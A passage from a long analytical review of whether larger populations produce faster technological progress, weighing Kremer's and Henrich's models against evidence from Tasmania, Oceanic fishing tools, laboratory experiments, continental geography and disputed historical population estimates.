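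Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the same studies show learning in two stages. Children first learn from their parents, then update what they learned if they see someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. Copying only parents is the special case p = 0 in Henrich's equation, and any copying from the best restores the effect of population. The reply is persuasive on this point, because the critics need people almost never to learn from an expert outside the family, and their evidence doesn't show that.

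### Were bone points hard to make?

A stronger objection from the critics comes from the Tasmanian record itself. In Henrich's model, a shrinking group loses the skills that are hardest to copy and keeps the easy ones. Vaesen and colleagues point out that making a bone point meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After Tasmanians stopped making bone points, they still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined and distributed ochre, pierced shells for necklaces, and learned long songs, dances and stories. Most of these skills look harder to learn than making a bone point.

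Henrich and colleagues did not answer this in their reply. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that the theory depends little on one example, given the support they see in other case studies, comparisons between societies and laboratory experiments. That may be a fair defence of the general theory, but it does not show that the theory explains what happened in Tasmania. In a further *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues said that they had never rejected the relevance of population size outright, only its use to explain the archaeological record.

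The lost skill may have been sewing. Diamond reports that 7,000 years ago Tasmanian bone tools resembled Australian awls, reamers and needles. Cutting and stitching a fitted cloak may well be harder to learn than making the needle, and people with no cloaks to sew would stop making needles. But this argument depends on clothing, which, unlike bone, does not survive.

There is also no agreed way to rank skills by difficulty. Henrich measures difficulty by how badly people copy a skill. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used Herbert Simon's definition, in which a skill is complex when its steps depend on one another, so that changing one upsets the others. They simulated groups of 10 and 500 people over 100 generations. The larger groups made greater average gains when skills were simple, but no longer did so consistently as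 the steps became more interdependent. With more interdependent steps, good performers stood out less from the rest, and a single copying error could undo earlier progress.

*Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (Madsen and Lipo, 2014) models skills that people must learn in sequence, as a child learns multiplication before long division. In the model, groups that taught learners the earlier steps they were missing built up richer sets of skills. Madsen and Lipo suspect that population size has a secondary effect, which other factors often overwhelm. If so, a small group that teaches well could keep difficult skills that a larger one loses.

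### From a minimum size to a scale effect

Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his model gives large populations a much smaller advantage than Kremer's does. In Kremer's simple version, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. In Henrich's, doubling the population adds 0.69b to the change in each generation, whether the group grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million.

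Kremer's and Henrich's models differ greatly for the larger regions. In 1500 the Old World had 29 times as many people as the Americas, so in Kremer's model its technology should have been growing 29 times as fast in percentage terms. If a quarter of each population are learners, as Henrich assumes for Tasmania, and a/b is 7, his equation gives a gain of about 12.0b per generation for the Old World and 8.6b for the Americas, so the Old World improves only about 40% faster. Kremer's simple model sets λ, the exponent on the workforce, to 1, while Henrich's equation behaves at Old World size as if λ were about 0.08.

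This applies the model far beyond its purpose, since a hundred million people cannot all find and copy one expert. The model also doesn't determine whether the gap would become a divergence, meaning a ratio between technology levels that keeps growing. If Henrich's skill score measures the level of technology directly, the ratio between the two regions levels off near 1.4. If the score is logarithmic, so that each extra point multiplies what people can do, the ratio grows without limit. Henrich did not need to choose between these interpretations, because he asked only whether skill rises or falls.

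Other models of culture give different results for how much additional people help. In a model that Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas adapted from Henrich's, Vaesen found that increasing the number of learners from 250 to 1,000 made almost no difference to the skills a group could sustain. He contrasted this with the general scale effect in economic models. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) presents a model in which people combine existing inventions into new ones. It measures the number of separate inventions rather than skill at one craft, and small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on that number.

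The Tasmanian case cannot distinguish between these models, because Tasmania's population was in the range where most of them predict that population size matters. If Henrich's account holds, the case is evidence that difficult crafts need a minimum of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand learners, and the Americas and the Old World were both far above that. Tasmania and Flinders Island may then rank at the bottom of Kremer's list because they fell below a threshold, not because of a proportional scale effect. That would leave only the Old World, the Americas and Australia to support the proportional effect, and three regions would fall into order of land area by chance one time in six.

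## Do larger populations have richer technology in wider samples and experiments?

Tasmania is a single case, and nobody recorded why its people stopped making bone tools. Researchers have looked for the same effect more widely by counting tools in dozens of societies of roughly known size and by asking groups of volunteers to make something. Larger populations often, but not always, do better in these studies, and their lead in technology is far smaller than their lead in size.

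### Fishing tools on Pacific islands

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared ten island societies that fished and farmed, at about the time of early contact with Europeans. They searched ethnographic records for every type of tool that each society used to get food from the sea, and counted the parts in each tool. They also classed each society's contact with others as high or low, because the records didn't allow a finer measure.

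| Society | Population | Contact | Types of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | high | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | high | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 | 5.4 |
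| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 | 6.6 |

Societies with more people generally had more types of tool and more complicated ones, but the increase was gradual. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many types of tool. A line fitted to the logarithms of population and tool types gives about 21% more types for each doubling of population and explains about 65% of the variation. The trend doesn't depend on Hawaii, which had far more people than the other societies. Without it, the increase per doubling is slightly higher, at 27%.

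Contact seems to help too. Four of the five high-contact societies had more types of tool than the line predicts for their size, and four of the five low-contact societies had fewer. Yap, a high-contact society with under 5,000 people, had 43 types, while Manus, a low-contact society with 13,000 people, had only 28. The Trobriand Islanders were the high-contact exception, with few types of tool. With only five societies in each group, this is weak evidence.

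It is as uncertain here as in Kremer's regions whether larger populations cause better technology or result from it, because tools that catch more fish also feed more people. With α at two-thirds, his equations imply that among islands of equal size, each doubling of population would go with 26% better technology even if population had no influence on invention. That is very close to the Oceanic figures, but the match may be a coincidence, since the islands differ in area and a count of fishing tools is not what Kremer means by technology.

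### Why farmers and foragers might differ

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger test on 40 farming and herding societies, from Pukapuka in the Cook Islands to Korea. Collard and colleagues counted all the tools people used to produce, process or store food, and the parts of those tools. Population size alone accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. Adding rainfall and temperature, as rough measures of the risk of food shortage, raised those shares only to 30% and 41%, and population remained the only variable with a significant effect.

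In an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups from around the world, however, Collard and others found no effect of population. Only their climate measures, temperature and the amount of plant growth, had an effect, and they again took these to indicate risk. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Read (2012) also favours risk as an explanation, along with how often people moved camp each year, and denies that the Oceanic data support Henrich's model. *Tool use as adaptation* reports that a later study of foragers in western North America also tended to support the risk explanation.

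The risk explanation does not always hold either. Foragers on the inland plateau of the Pacific Northwest apparently lived in a riskier environment than those on the coast, but the two groups' tools did not differ in the way it predicts.

Collard and colleagues suggest several reasons why farmers and foragers might differ. The way people get food may determine whether their tools are shaped more by risk, as with foragers, or by population, as with farmers, though this mostly restates the finding. Foragers may also have stronger customs of sharing knowledge, which would protect small groups from losing skills. Finally, population may have little effect below some threshold. The largest foraging group in the earlier study had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming societies were much larger.

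The Oceanic table does not fit a population threshold of 12,000 very well. Seven of its ten societies were smaller than that, and the larger of those seven still tended to have more types of tool. But seven societies are too few to rule out the threshold.

Kline and Boyd offer a different explanation for why the earlier tests found no effect. Henrich's model includes learners in neighbouring groups, but the tests used population counts for single groups, which leave those learners out. Collard and colleagues reject this explanation because they used the same kind of raw population estimate for farmers and did find an effect. But their argument works only if raw estimates are equally misleading for foragers and farmers. If foragers learned more from outsiders than farmers did, the error would be larger for foragers and could hide a real effect. Without data on contact rates, neither side can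 show that it is right.

Kremer's regions have the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since few people in the Old World dealt with anyone from its other end. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) cites theoretical work in which a large but mostly unconnected population has a lower "effective" size than a small, moderately connected one. The effective size of the Old World in 1500 is unknown.

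### Larger groups in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher sets the size of the group, so better tools cannot be the reason for the larger population. Two well-known experiments found that larger groups did better. Derex and colleagues (2013) had people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and members of larger groups produced better ones. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) passed skills such as image editing and knot tying down a chain of learners, with new people in each generation. Newcomers could learn from one person in the previous generation in some chains and from five in others. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes the chains with five as markedly more successful.

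These results may be better evidence about keeping technology than about improving it. *Complexity and technological evolution* interprets the Derex experiment as evidence that larger groups are better at maintaining a technology, not that they make it more complex. If that is right, the experiment supports Henrich's account of loss more than Kremer's account of growth.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, suspected that both experiments had made learning from a crowd too easy. Participants could see everyone's scores and then look only at the best person's work. To test population size by itself, Fay and colleagues asked 543 students to build paper planes and measured how far each plane flew. Most students built one plane each, after looking at all one, two or four planes from the previous generation of their chain.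 They had the same average viewing time per plane, whatever the group size. The other students worked alone and each built eight planes in a row.

| What the builder could learn from | Change in flight distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Own earlier planes only | +1.38 m |
| One other person | +1.21 m |
| Two other people | +0.22 m |
| Four other people | −0.23 m |

The chains with one model improved, but those with two or four did not. Fay and colleagues warn against comparing the solitary builders directly with the rest, because the solitary builders had much more practice. The larger groups did start with an advantage. In the first generation, the best plane in a group of four flew farther than the best in smaller groups, and the four planes varied more.

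The students failed to build on that advantage, probably because they copied less accurately. Raters who compared photographs of planes from successive generations found less resemblance as the number of models rose. Students in every condition copied the better planes more closely, so they were not choosing badly. Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes, with four sets of folds and four flight distances, were more than people could hold in mind. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

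The experiments suggest that extra people help when learners can find the best work and ignore the rest. Henrich assumes in his model that they can. In the paper-plane experiment, learners could not ignore any of the work, which is also unrealistic, since people outside a laboratory can usually choose whom to watch. The groups in all these experiments were too small to show much about the difference between one million people and ten million.

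Fay and colleagues also mention research finding that the average number of ideas per person falls as a brainstorming group grows. A group of ten may well produce more ideas than a group of five, but not twice as many, which corresponds to a λ (the exponent on the workforce) below Kremer's value of 1.

### When connection reduces variety

In Derex and Boyd's computer-based experiment, *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), people and learning bots produced virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than anyone could produce alone in the same time. They did best when the population was large and only partly connected, even though connecting everyone would have given each person more ideas to learn from. In *Divide and conquer* (2018), Derex, Perreault and Boyd argued that an intermediate amount of fragmentation is best for accumulating culture. Beheim explains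 that good ideas cannot spread between groups that have no contact, but if everyone is in contact, the whole population may settle on one solution too soon and abandon the others.

*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2025) uses a simulation to show how this can happen. Each simulated person starts with no traits and a limited amount of effort to use. On each turn, they look at their most successful neighbour. If that neighbour has got further than they have, they copy the next trait they need, which takes 5 units of effort. If there is nothing to copy, they try to invent a trait, which takes 10. About half of all inventions are worthless, and a few are extremely valuable.

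Someone with many neighbours can almost always find something to copy, so they rarely try to invent. As connections increased in a population of 100, people built up longer sequences of traits, but the number of different traits fell rapidly. Because people tried to invent less often, the population also missed more of the rare valuable inventions. People with very few neighbours, however, seldom found out about a valuable invention elsewhere, and the average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of connections.

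Czaplicka and colleagues then added an algorithm that knows every invention so far and recommends the most valuable one that a person is ready to learn. The highest payoff came when people had only one neighbour on average and relied on the algorithm about 70% of the time. Relying on it all the time was never best, because some people have to invent things for it to recommend. (Copies of one AI system might be short of variety for a related reason, which a later section takes up.)

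*Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes another simulation with the same trade-off. Larger populations kept more traits, while denser connections made people more skilled at fewer things. Once people had about five connections each, their skill rose suddenly and they became specialists.

The board game Go provides a historical case. Beheim analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. He measured variety as an effective number of openings, which gives common openings more weight than rare ones. Variety was greatest when the number of players was intermediate. It peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and the periods with the most players had some of the lowest variety on record. Over the same decades, players shifted from many small communities to a few very large ones.

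This fits the simulations, but a drop in variety doesn't have to mean a lack of progress, since players may have dropped some openings after working out that they were bad. Beheim points out that Go programs trained without any human games settled on much the same openings as people do. The internet also arrived and the rules changed as the number of players grew, so population growth may not have caused the drop in variety.

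The work on connection implies that the Old World's advantage over Kremer's other regions may have come partly from being divided. China, India and Europe could each try different things and then borrow what worked. If so, the Old World's geography mattered as well as its population, and a single crowded region of the same size might have done worse.

### A possible threshold in Colombia

Archaeologists have also looked for a population threshold in the archaeological record. In *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026) collected 2,083 radiocarbon dates from Colombia and used the number of dates as a measure of human activity. They then looked at when four technologies first appeared. They propose that inventions spread slowly and one at a time below some effective population, while above it several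 appear close together if conditions are stable.

Activity grew by about 0.8% a century until roughly 3,600 years ago, and by about 11% a century after that. Metalworking and raised fields (earth platforms that keep crops out of flood water) both appeared close to the change. Plant management and pottery began much earlier, around 11,700 and 6,800 years ago. Fajardo and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits a threshold better than it fits the view that people invent when the climate forces them to.

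The evidence is thin, though, with only seven dates for metalworking and four for raised fields, which are estimated to have begun between about 4,800 and 3,100 years ago. The statistical model also assumed from the start that the change in growth happened close to 3,500 years ago, probably within 400 years either way, so the analysis was unlikely to find a change at the time of the first pottery. And Colombians may not have invented metalworking independently, since people near Lake Titicaca were already working gold about 4,000 years ago and Fajardo and colleagues see signs of influence from the Andes.

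More activity also doesn't necessarily mean more people. Settlement evidence puts the largest increases in Colombia's population at about 2,000 years ago or later, so Fajardo and colleagues suspect that the earlier change was in how people were organised and connected. If they are right, the Colombian record is evidence about contact at least as much as about population size.

### The shape of the relationship

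A proportional effect has the least support, and nothing in Oceania looks like twice as many tools for twice as many people. It is harder to say which flatter curve is right. Collard and colleagues took the logarithm of population before their analysis because the theory predicts a curve that flattens, so their results do not test that curve against a straight line. The Oceanic data fit a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of population adds about seven types of tool, roughly as well as they fit the curve on which each doubling adds 21%.

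The choice of curve matters little on small islands but a lot between continents. The Old World had 29 times the population of the Americas, so it would have 29 times as many types of tool if the effect were proportional. The 21% curve gives about 2.5 times as many, and the logarithmic curve about 1.3 times. We can't infer what Eurasia was like from ten fishing societies, but the calculation shows how much of Kremer's gap depends on assuming a proportional effect, which the field studies don't support.

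The simulations mostly suggest a logarithmic relationship between population size and technology. In the Czaplicka model, the highest payoff that a fully connected population reached rose with the logarithm of its size, and Henrich's equation also contains a logarithm. This agreement is limited evidence, because both models assume that very good ideas are rare and that everyone copies the best person they can find, and under those assumptions each extra person adds less than the one before. *Innovation rate and population structure moderate the effect of population size* reports a third simulation, in which population size matters mainly when populations are small.

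In Kremer's model, population sets how fast technology grows, so a larger region keeps pulling further ahead. The field studies count tools at one moment, which measures how much technology a population has but not how fast it gains more. *Break your toys and glue them back together*, which fits Henrich's equation to the Oceanic data, adds the date at which people settled each place. Settlers reached Hawaii about 800 years ago, Chuuk about 600 years ago, and the other eight places around 3,000 years ago. If tools kept accumulating, the older societies should have had a long head start, but Hawaii had the most types of tool and Chuuk had more than most. The comparison is imperfect because the first settlers brought tools with them, but it suggests that a population of a given size adds tools only up to a certain number.

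The general version of Kremer's equation can describe such a limit. Suppose that people add g p^λ A^φ to technology each year and also lose a fixed share of it, with φ below 1. Technology settles where gains and losses balance, and that level rises with population to the power

λ / (1 − φ)

For the Oceanic tools, this exponent is about 0.27. If existing tools neither help nor hinder further invention, φ is 0 and λ is 0.27. If λ is 1 instead, φ must be about −2.7, which means each new tool made the next one much harder to find. The tool counts are consistent with either possibility, and if larger populations are partly the result of better tools, the true exponent is smaller than 0.27. If λ and φ are both 1, as in Kremer's simple model, technology does not settle at a fixed level.

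## Could something other than population explain the ranking?

Kremer's odds, one in 24 for the four inhabited regions and one in 120 for all five, are evidence only against luck. Suppose large landmasses did better because they had more kinds of animal to tame. The regions would then rank by size every time, just as they would if the number of inventors determined the ranking. Finding them in that order makes either explanation up to 24 times more credible compared with luck, but it doesn't help us choose between the two.

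The odds also make a chance match look slightly less likely than it is. They treat the regions as independent, although Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were one landmass during the ice age and their people probably started out with much the same tools. They also depend on Tasmania ranking below Australia, which it does on tools but perhaps not on population density. If we also accept orders with one pair of adjacent ranks swapped, the chance of a match by luck is four in 24, or one in six.

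Tasmania and Australia also shared many plants and animals. Most rival explanations are therefore about why the Old World was ahead of the Americas and why the Americas were ahead of Australia.

### Plants, animals and the shape of continents

Diamond had blamed isolation for Tasmania's losses, but in 1997 he explained the differences between continents by their wild species and geography. Farming needs wild plants worth sowing and animals that people can herd, and Eurasia had far more of both. *Population and Technology* (Birchenall 2007) repeats some of Diamond's counts. Eurasia had more than 30 species of large-seeded grass, compared with five in Central America, two in South America and four in sub-Saharan Africa. The Americas had the llama, but sub-Saharan Africa had no large mammal that looked suitable for herding. Eurasia also stretches from east to west, so crops could spread a long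 way within a similar climate, while crops in the Americas and Africa had to cross deserts and tropics.

Area explains part of this, since a larger continent has room for more species. In 2005, the economists Olsson and Hibbs turned Diamond's argument into a statistical model that included a continent's size among the causes, along with its climate and axis. But Eurasia's advantage is out of proportion to its size. Excluding sub-Saharan Africa, Kremer's Old World has a little over twice sub-Saharan Africa's area but more than seven times as many large-seeded grasses. Area also doesn't determine the direction of a continent's axis, which depends on its shape.

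Olsson and Hibbs found that these early endowments predict national incomes today fairly well. *Another, Simpler Look*, a critique of their work, objects that they skip everything between the eve of farming and the present. It compares regions at sixteen dates over ten thousand years and finds that their order holds only for limited periods. Sumer, Egypt, Rome and China all lost their leads. This is a good objection to the idea that geography predetermined today's incomes. It matters less for Kremer's regions, because those reversals took place within the Old World, where people could copy each other. The critique gives no example of the Americas overtaking Eurasia before 1500.

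Kremer and Diamond can both derive the same ranking from land area. In Kremer's account, more land means more people and therefore more inventors. In Diamond's, more land means more useful species, which make farming easier, and farming then feeds more people. Only Kremer's explanation is a scale effect, and only his could carry over to AI, because running more AI researchers does not give a company anything like Diamond's useful species.

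The shortage of animals in some regions may have a cause unrelated to area. Riahi (2023), in *Macroevolutionary Origins of Comparative Development*, links it to the extinction of large mammals as humans spread out of Africa. Extinctions were negligible in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, moderate in Eurasia, and massive in the Americas and Australia. Riahi argues that neither extreme favoured farming. Africans still had plenty of game and little reason to manage it, while people in the Americas and Australia had few suitable animals left. In Eurasia, game became scarce enough for people to start managing herds, and some species tolerated this well.

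Extinction rates rise with distance from East Africa along the route people took, so extinction is a real alternative to population as an explanation. But it does not explain the whole ranking. Extinctions were massive in both the Americas and Australia, yet people in the Americas farmed and built cities while Australians did neither. The theory also depends on a moderate extinction rate being best, and there are only a few continents to test that on. Riahi's most striking result is that extinction accounts for nearly all of the gap in growth between sub-Saharan Africa and other regions, but it concerns the last 500 years, after contact had resumed.

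### Who arrived first and who farmed first

Length of settlement could explain why the Old World was ahead, since people had lived there longest, but it doesn't explain the order of the other regions. By Birchenall's dates, people reached the Americas about 15,000 years ago, some 30,000 years after they reached Australia. If length of settlement determined the ranking, Australia should have been well ahead of the Americas.

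The date when farming began explains the ranking better. People were farming in the Near East about 10,000 years ago and in southern China about 8,500 years ago. Farming began in Mexico about 4,750 years ago, and Australians had not taken it up when Europeans arrived. An early start also seems to have had lasting effects. Ashraf, Galor and Özak (2009), in *Isolation and Development*, compared countries within the Old World and found that those with earlier farming and more arable land had more people per square kilometre in 1500.

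But farming is a technology, so when it began is part of what we want to explain. *Spread of the cycles* says that people invented it independently at least six to ten times, and describes how population might have affected the timing. Early farmers often got less food for their effort than foragers. As foragers became more crowded, each extra hour of hunting or gathering brought in less food, until some farming was worth the effort. On this account, early farming is partly an effect of population. However, the trigger is crowding, not total numbers, and Kremer assumes that all the regions started out equally crowded.

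Birchenall doubts that crowding led people to start farming. Farming made people less healthy, and it began in several distant places within a few thousand years, which suggests a global cause, such as a change in climate.

Kremer's equation does little to explain the date either. Farming began in the Near East only about 2,000 years after the date he uses for the separation. According to his fitted equation, the Old World was by then just 11% more densely populated than the Americas, and its technology was less than 4% better. Its main advantage was having more than twice as many people, and therefore more chances for someone to start farming. If everyone had the same chance, the first farmer would have lived in the Old World about seven times in ten. That advantage is real but modest, and a lead of 5,000 years may owe as much to luck or to wild wheat. The odds would also be nearly the same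 if they depended on land area instead of population, as they might, because more land includes more valleys with the right plants.

New Guinea is an exception to the pattern of larger landmasses having more advanced technology. Its people may have invented farming independently, although Birchenall notes that this is disputed. Australia is about ten times as large, and its people traded with New Guinea, but they remained foragers. New Guinea's outside contacts exclude it from Kremer's set of isolated regions, but it still shows that local conditions can outweigh size and that people do not always adopt a technology they come across.

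### More people in Africa, but later farming

Birchenall argues that Kremer's relationship between population and technology fails in sub-Saharan Africa, which Kremer counted as part of the Old World. He claims that the region had more people than Eurasia for most of human history, yet farming began there only about 4,000 years ago, later than in any of the other centres he lists.

There was no census, so he infers past population from genes. Mutations make people's genes differ, and a larger population has more of them. In a small population, people are more likely to inherit the same copy of a gene from a recent shared ancestor, which reduces the differences. In the standard model, the two forces balance at

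H = 2μNₑ / (1 + 2μNₑ)

Here H is the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ, μ is the mutation rate, and Nₑ is the effective population, the size of an idealised population that would have the same diversity. More people means a higher H.

Genetic diversity is highest in Africa. In one stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, two people differ by an average of 0.022 in Africa, 0.015 in Asia and 0.009 in Europe. Birchenall cites an estimate by Relethford and Jorde that, before farming, Africa had 73% of the effective population, Europe 18% and East Asia 9%.

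This is weak evidence about how many people each region had from 10,000 BC on, which is what Kremer's predictions depend on. Diversity increases with a population's age as well as its size, and Birchenall accepts that current methods cannot separate the two. The effective population is also an average over a very long period, and times when few people were alive pull it down heavily. The small groups that left Africa would have left their descendants with low diversity even if those descendants were numerous by 10,000 BC. The genetic evidence is more of a problem for extending Kremer's model back to the origin of our species.

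Birchenall also compares Africa with the Americas after farming began. Sub-Saharan Africa and the land from Mexico southwards are similar in several ways. Both cross the equator, run from north to south and had few animals to tame, and farming began in them at about the same time. These are the population estimates he takes from the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, in millions:

| Region | Land (million km²) | 400 BC | AD 1 | 1000 | 1500 |
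|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25 | 7 | 12 | 30 | 78 |
| South and Central America | 20 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 39 |

Africa's population grew faster than that of the Americas and ended up twice as large. But Birchenall counts eight cities of more than 100,000 people in the Americas between 1000 BC and AD 1000, and none in Africa south of the Sahara. Teotihuacan, near present-day Mexico City, was one of the ten largest cities in the world in AD 400.

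How much this weakens the population explanation depends on whether cities are a good measure of technology. Africans south of the Sahara smelted iron, which nobody in the Americas did. Africa is also well ahead of the Americas on Comin and colleagues' scores for 1500, although those include North Africa. Twice the population seems not to have brought a clear lead in everything, which is a problem for a proportional scale effect but not for a weaker one. Birchenall marked the draft as very preliminary, and the populations in the table are rough guesses.

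### When isolation went with prosperity

In Kremer's account, being cut off from other people's ideas holds a region back, but Ashraf and colleagues found evidence that seems to point the other way. For each country in the Old World outside sub-Saharan Africa, they estimated how long it would take to reach the capital over land from every square kilometre of the Old World, and took the average. The average is 5.5 weeks for Georgia, 7.5 for China and 12.1 for Malaysia.

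Each extra week of travel time was associated with 25% higher population density in 1500 and 27% higher income per person in 2000. The density figure rose to 38% when the researchers compared countries on the same continent and allowed for when farming began, arable land, distance from leading cities and other factors. They suggest that people in remote places had to work out more for themselves, and that fewer raiders made property safer and gave people more reason to invest. These explanations are guesses, because the calculations relate travel times to outcomes without measuring either proposed cause.

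None of these countries was isolated in the way Tasmania was. New crops and ideas eventually reached Malaysia, for example. In the same calculations, places farther from the nearest leading city tended to have lower population density, as expected if borrowing ideas was useful. The result is about how much contact is best within a connected landmass, and it fits the simulations in which partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones. It does count against treating the Old World's 407 million people as a single pool of inventors in which more contact is always better.

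### Where the population figures come from

Kremer took most of his populations from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were open about their methods, telling readers "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economist Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population estimates, and considers most of those for years before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often started from a country's first census and worked backwards, and they seem to have assumed that populations grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. When they knew nothing about a country, they gave it the growth rate of one they thought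 was similar, so 35% of countries have the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. For the earliest dates, they tended to decide what kind of economy a country had and then how many people it could feed.

That last habit is the most serious problem for Kremer, because he uses population density to measure technology. If the atlas gives Australia a small population because its people were foragers, and the Americas a larger one because many people there were farmers, then the densities add nothing to what we already knew about technology in those places. Guinnane makes the same complaint about economists who use the atlas to measure economic growth.

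Some economists have also made the data look more detailed than they are. The atlas divides Africa into only 12 regions, but they have split these into about 50 modern countries by assuming, for example, that every country in a region had the same population density. Guinnane calls the resulting country figures "clones". When he removed the African clones from a well-known study of how potatoes affected population growth, its main result was no longer statistically significant.

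Later researchers have raised the population estimates for the Americas in particular. Angus Maddison, who compiled worldwide historical statistics, raised the estimate for the present-day United States in 1500 by 125%, according to Guinnane. Recent estimates for the land north of Mexico City still range from 1.2 to 6.1 million. Biraben's total for all the Americas in 1500 is 42 million, three times Kremer's 14 million. Birchenall mentions estimates as high as 100 million for Spanish America alone, although Spanish officials reported only 8 to 10 million there in 1574, after decades of epidemics and violence. Diamond's upper figure for Australia is one million, five times Kremer's.

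None of this changes how the three largest regions rank by population density. The Americas would have needed 186 million people to be as densely populated as the Old World, and Australia would have needed 2.8 million to be as densely populated as the Americas, even using Kremer's low figure for the Americas.

### How steeply density rises with area

The higher estimates do affect the other pattern that Kremer counts in his favour, that density rises more and more steeply with area. We can check this by calculating the slope between neighbouring regions in the ranking:

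slope = ln(ratio of densities) / ln(ratio of land areas)

At a slope of 1, twice the land goes with twice the density, and at a slope of 2, with four times the density. On Kremer's figures, the Americas have 5.0 times Australia's land and 14.0 times its density. The slope is the natural log of the density ratio divided by that of the land ratio, which is 2.64/1.61, or 1.64. The Old World has 2.19 times the land of the Americas and 13.3 times their density, so the slope is 2.59/0.78, or 3.31. The slope doubles, as Kremer's account requires.

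The slopes below use different population figures for Australia and the Americas but keep the Old World at 407 million. The figure of 60 million for the Americas is only an illustration from within the disputed range.

| People in Australia | People in the Americas | Slope, Australia to Americas | Slope, Americas to Old World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 14 million | 1.64 | 3.31 |
| 200,000 | 42 million | 2.32 | 1.91 |
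| 200,000 | 60 million | 2.55 | 1.45 |
| 1 million | 14 million | 0.64 | 3.31 |
| 1 million | 42 million | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| 1 million | 60 million | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| Kremer's fitted equation | | 0.32 | 5.70 |

With 60 million people in the Americas, the slope no longer rises. The pattern reverses when the American population is above about 34 million if Australia had 200,000 people, or above about 57 million if Australia had a million. Much of Australia is desert, and counting only half its land brings the two slopes for 200,000 Australians and 60 million Americans to 1.48 and 1.45, although the Old World has a lot of desert too.

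So the figures cannot show whether density rises faster and faster with area. Kremer's equation predicts a far sharper bend than any of these combinations produce, and higher estimates for the Americas move the data further from that prediction. A slope that stays near 1.5 would mean that larger regions had denser populations, but it would fit a large region with a fixed proportional lead just as well as one whose lead keeps growing.

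### Did growth speed up before 1500?

Kremer's other main evidence is that world population grew faster as it became larger. Much of that evidence comes from the same atlas. Ben Garfinkel examined the data and explained his doubts in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC are ultimately based on one speculative paragraph in an older book.

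Nobody disputes that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks the data fit a one-off change at least as well as the continuation of an ancient trend. Using Kremer's figures up to 1700, he fitted a curve in which the growth rate depends on population raised to some power. The power came out between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. A power of zero would mean that the growth rate did not depend on population, and in Kremer's simple model, the power is 1.

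Birchenall reached a similar result. Using data up to 1400, he found no strong relationship between population and its growth rate, and a curve fitted to the figures up to 1500 puts world population in 2000 at less than a billion. He also points out that some of the early acceleration comes from how the early populations were estimated. Kremer took his earliest figures from Edward Deevey, who assumed that people had steadily occupied more land and lived on it more densely, and who later described his own treatment as "not very professional".

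Kremer had anticipated some of these criticisms. He gave longer periods more weight because their average growth rates are less noisy, and population then had a significant effect in every sample ending after 4000 BC. He also argued that if McEvedy and Jones filled gaps by assuming steady percentage growth, they made acceleration harder to find. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that the atlas was biased in his favour, but it doesn't make the guessed figures any more reliable.

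Radiocarbon dates can be used to estimate population without relying on the atlas, since more people should leave more datable remains. Garfinkel thought several such studies showed separate bursts of growth in different places, often around the time intensive farming began. He expected a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz to replace his own. Lintz also found a few jumps, long periods of stagnation and no clear overall trend until the last few hundred years.

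In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, but he did not accept that this favours a one-off change. He thinks gradual acceleration with a lot of random variation is the simpler theory, because a series of separate growth eras needs more assumptions to fit the same history. He does not trust the radiocarbon record to measure growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Fajardo and colleagues had the same difficulty in Colombia.

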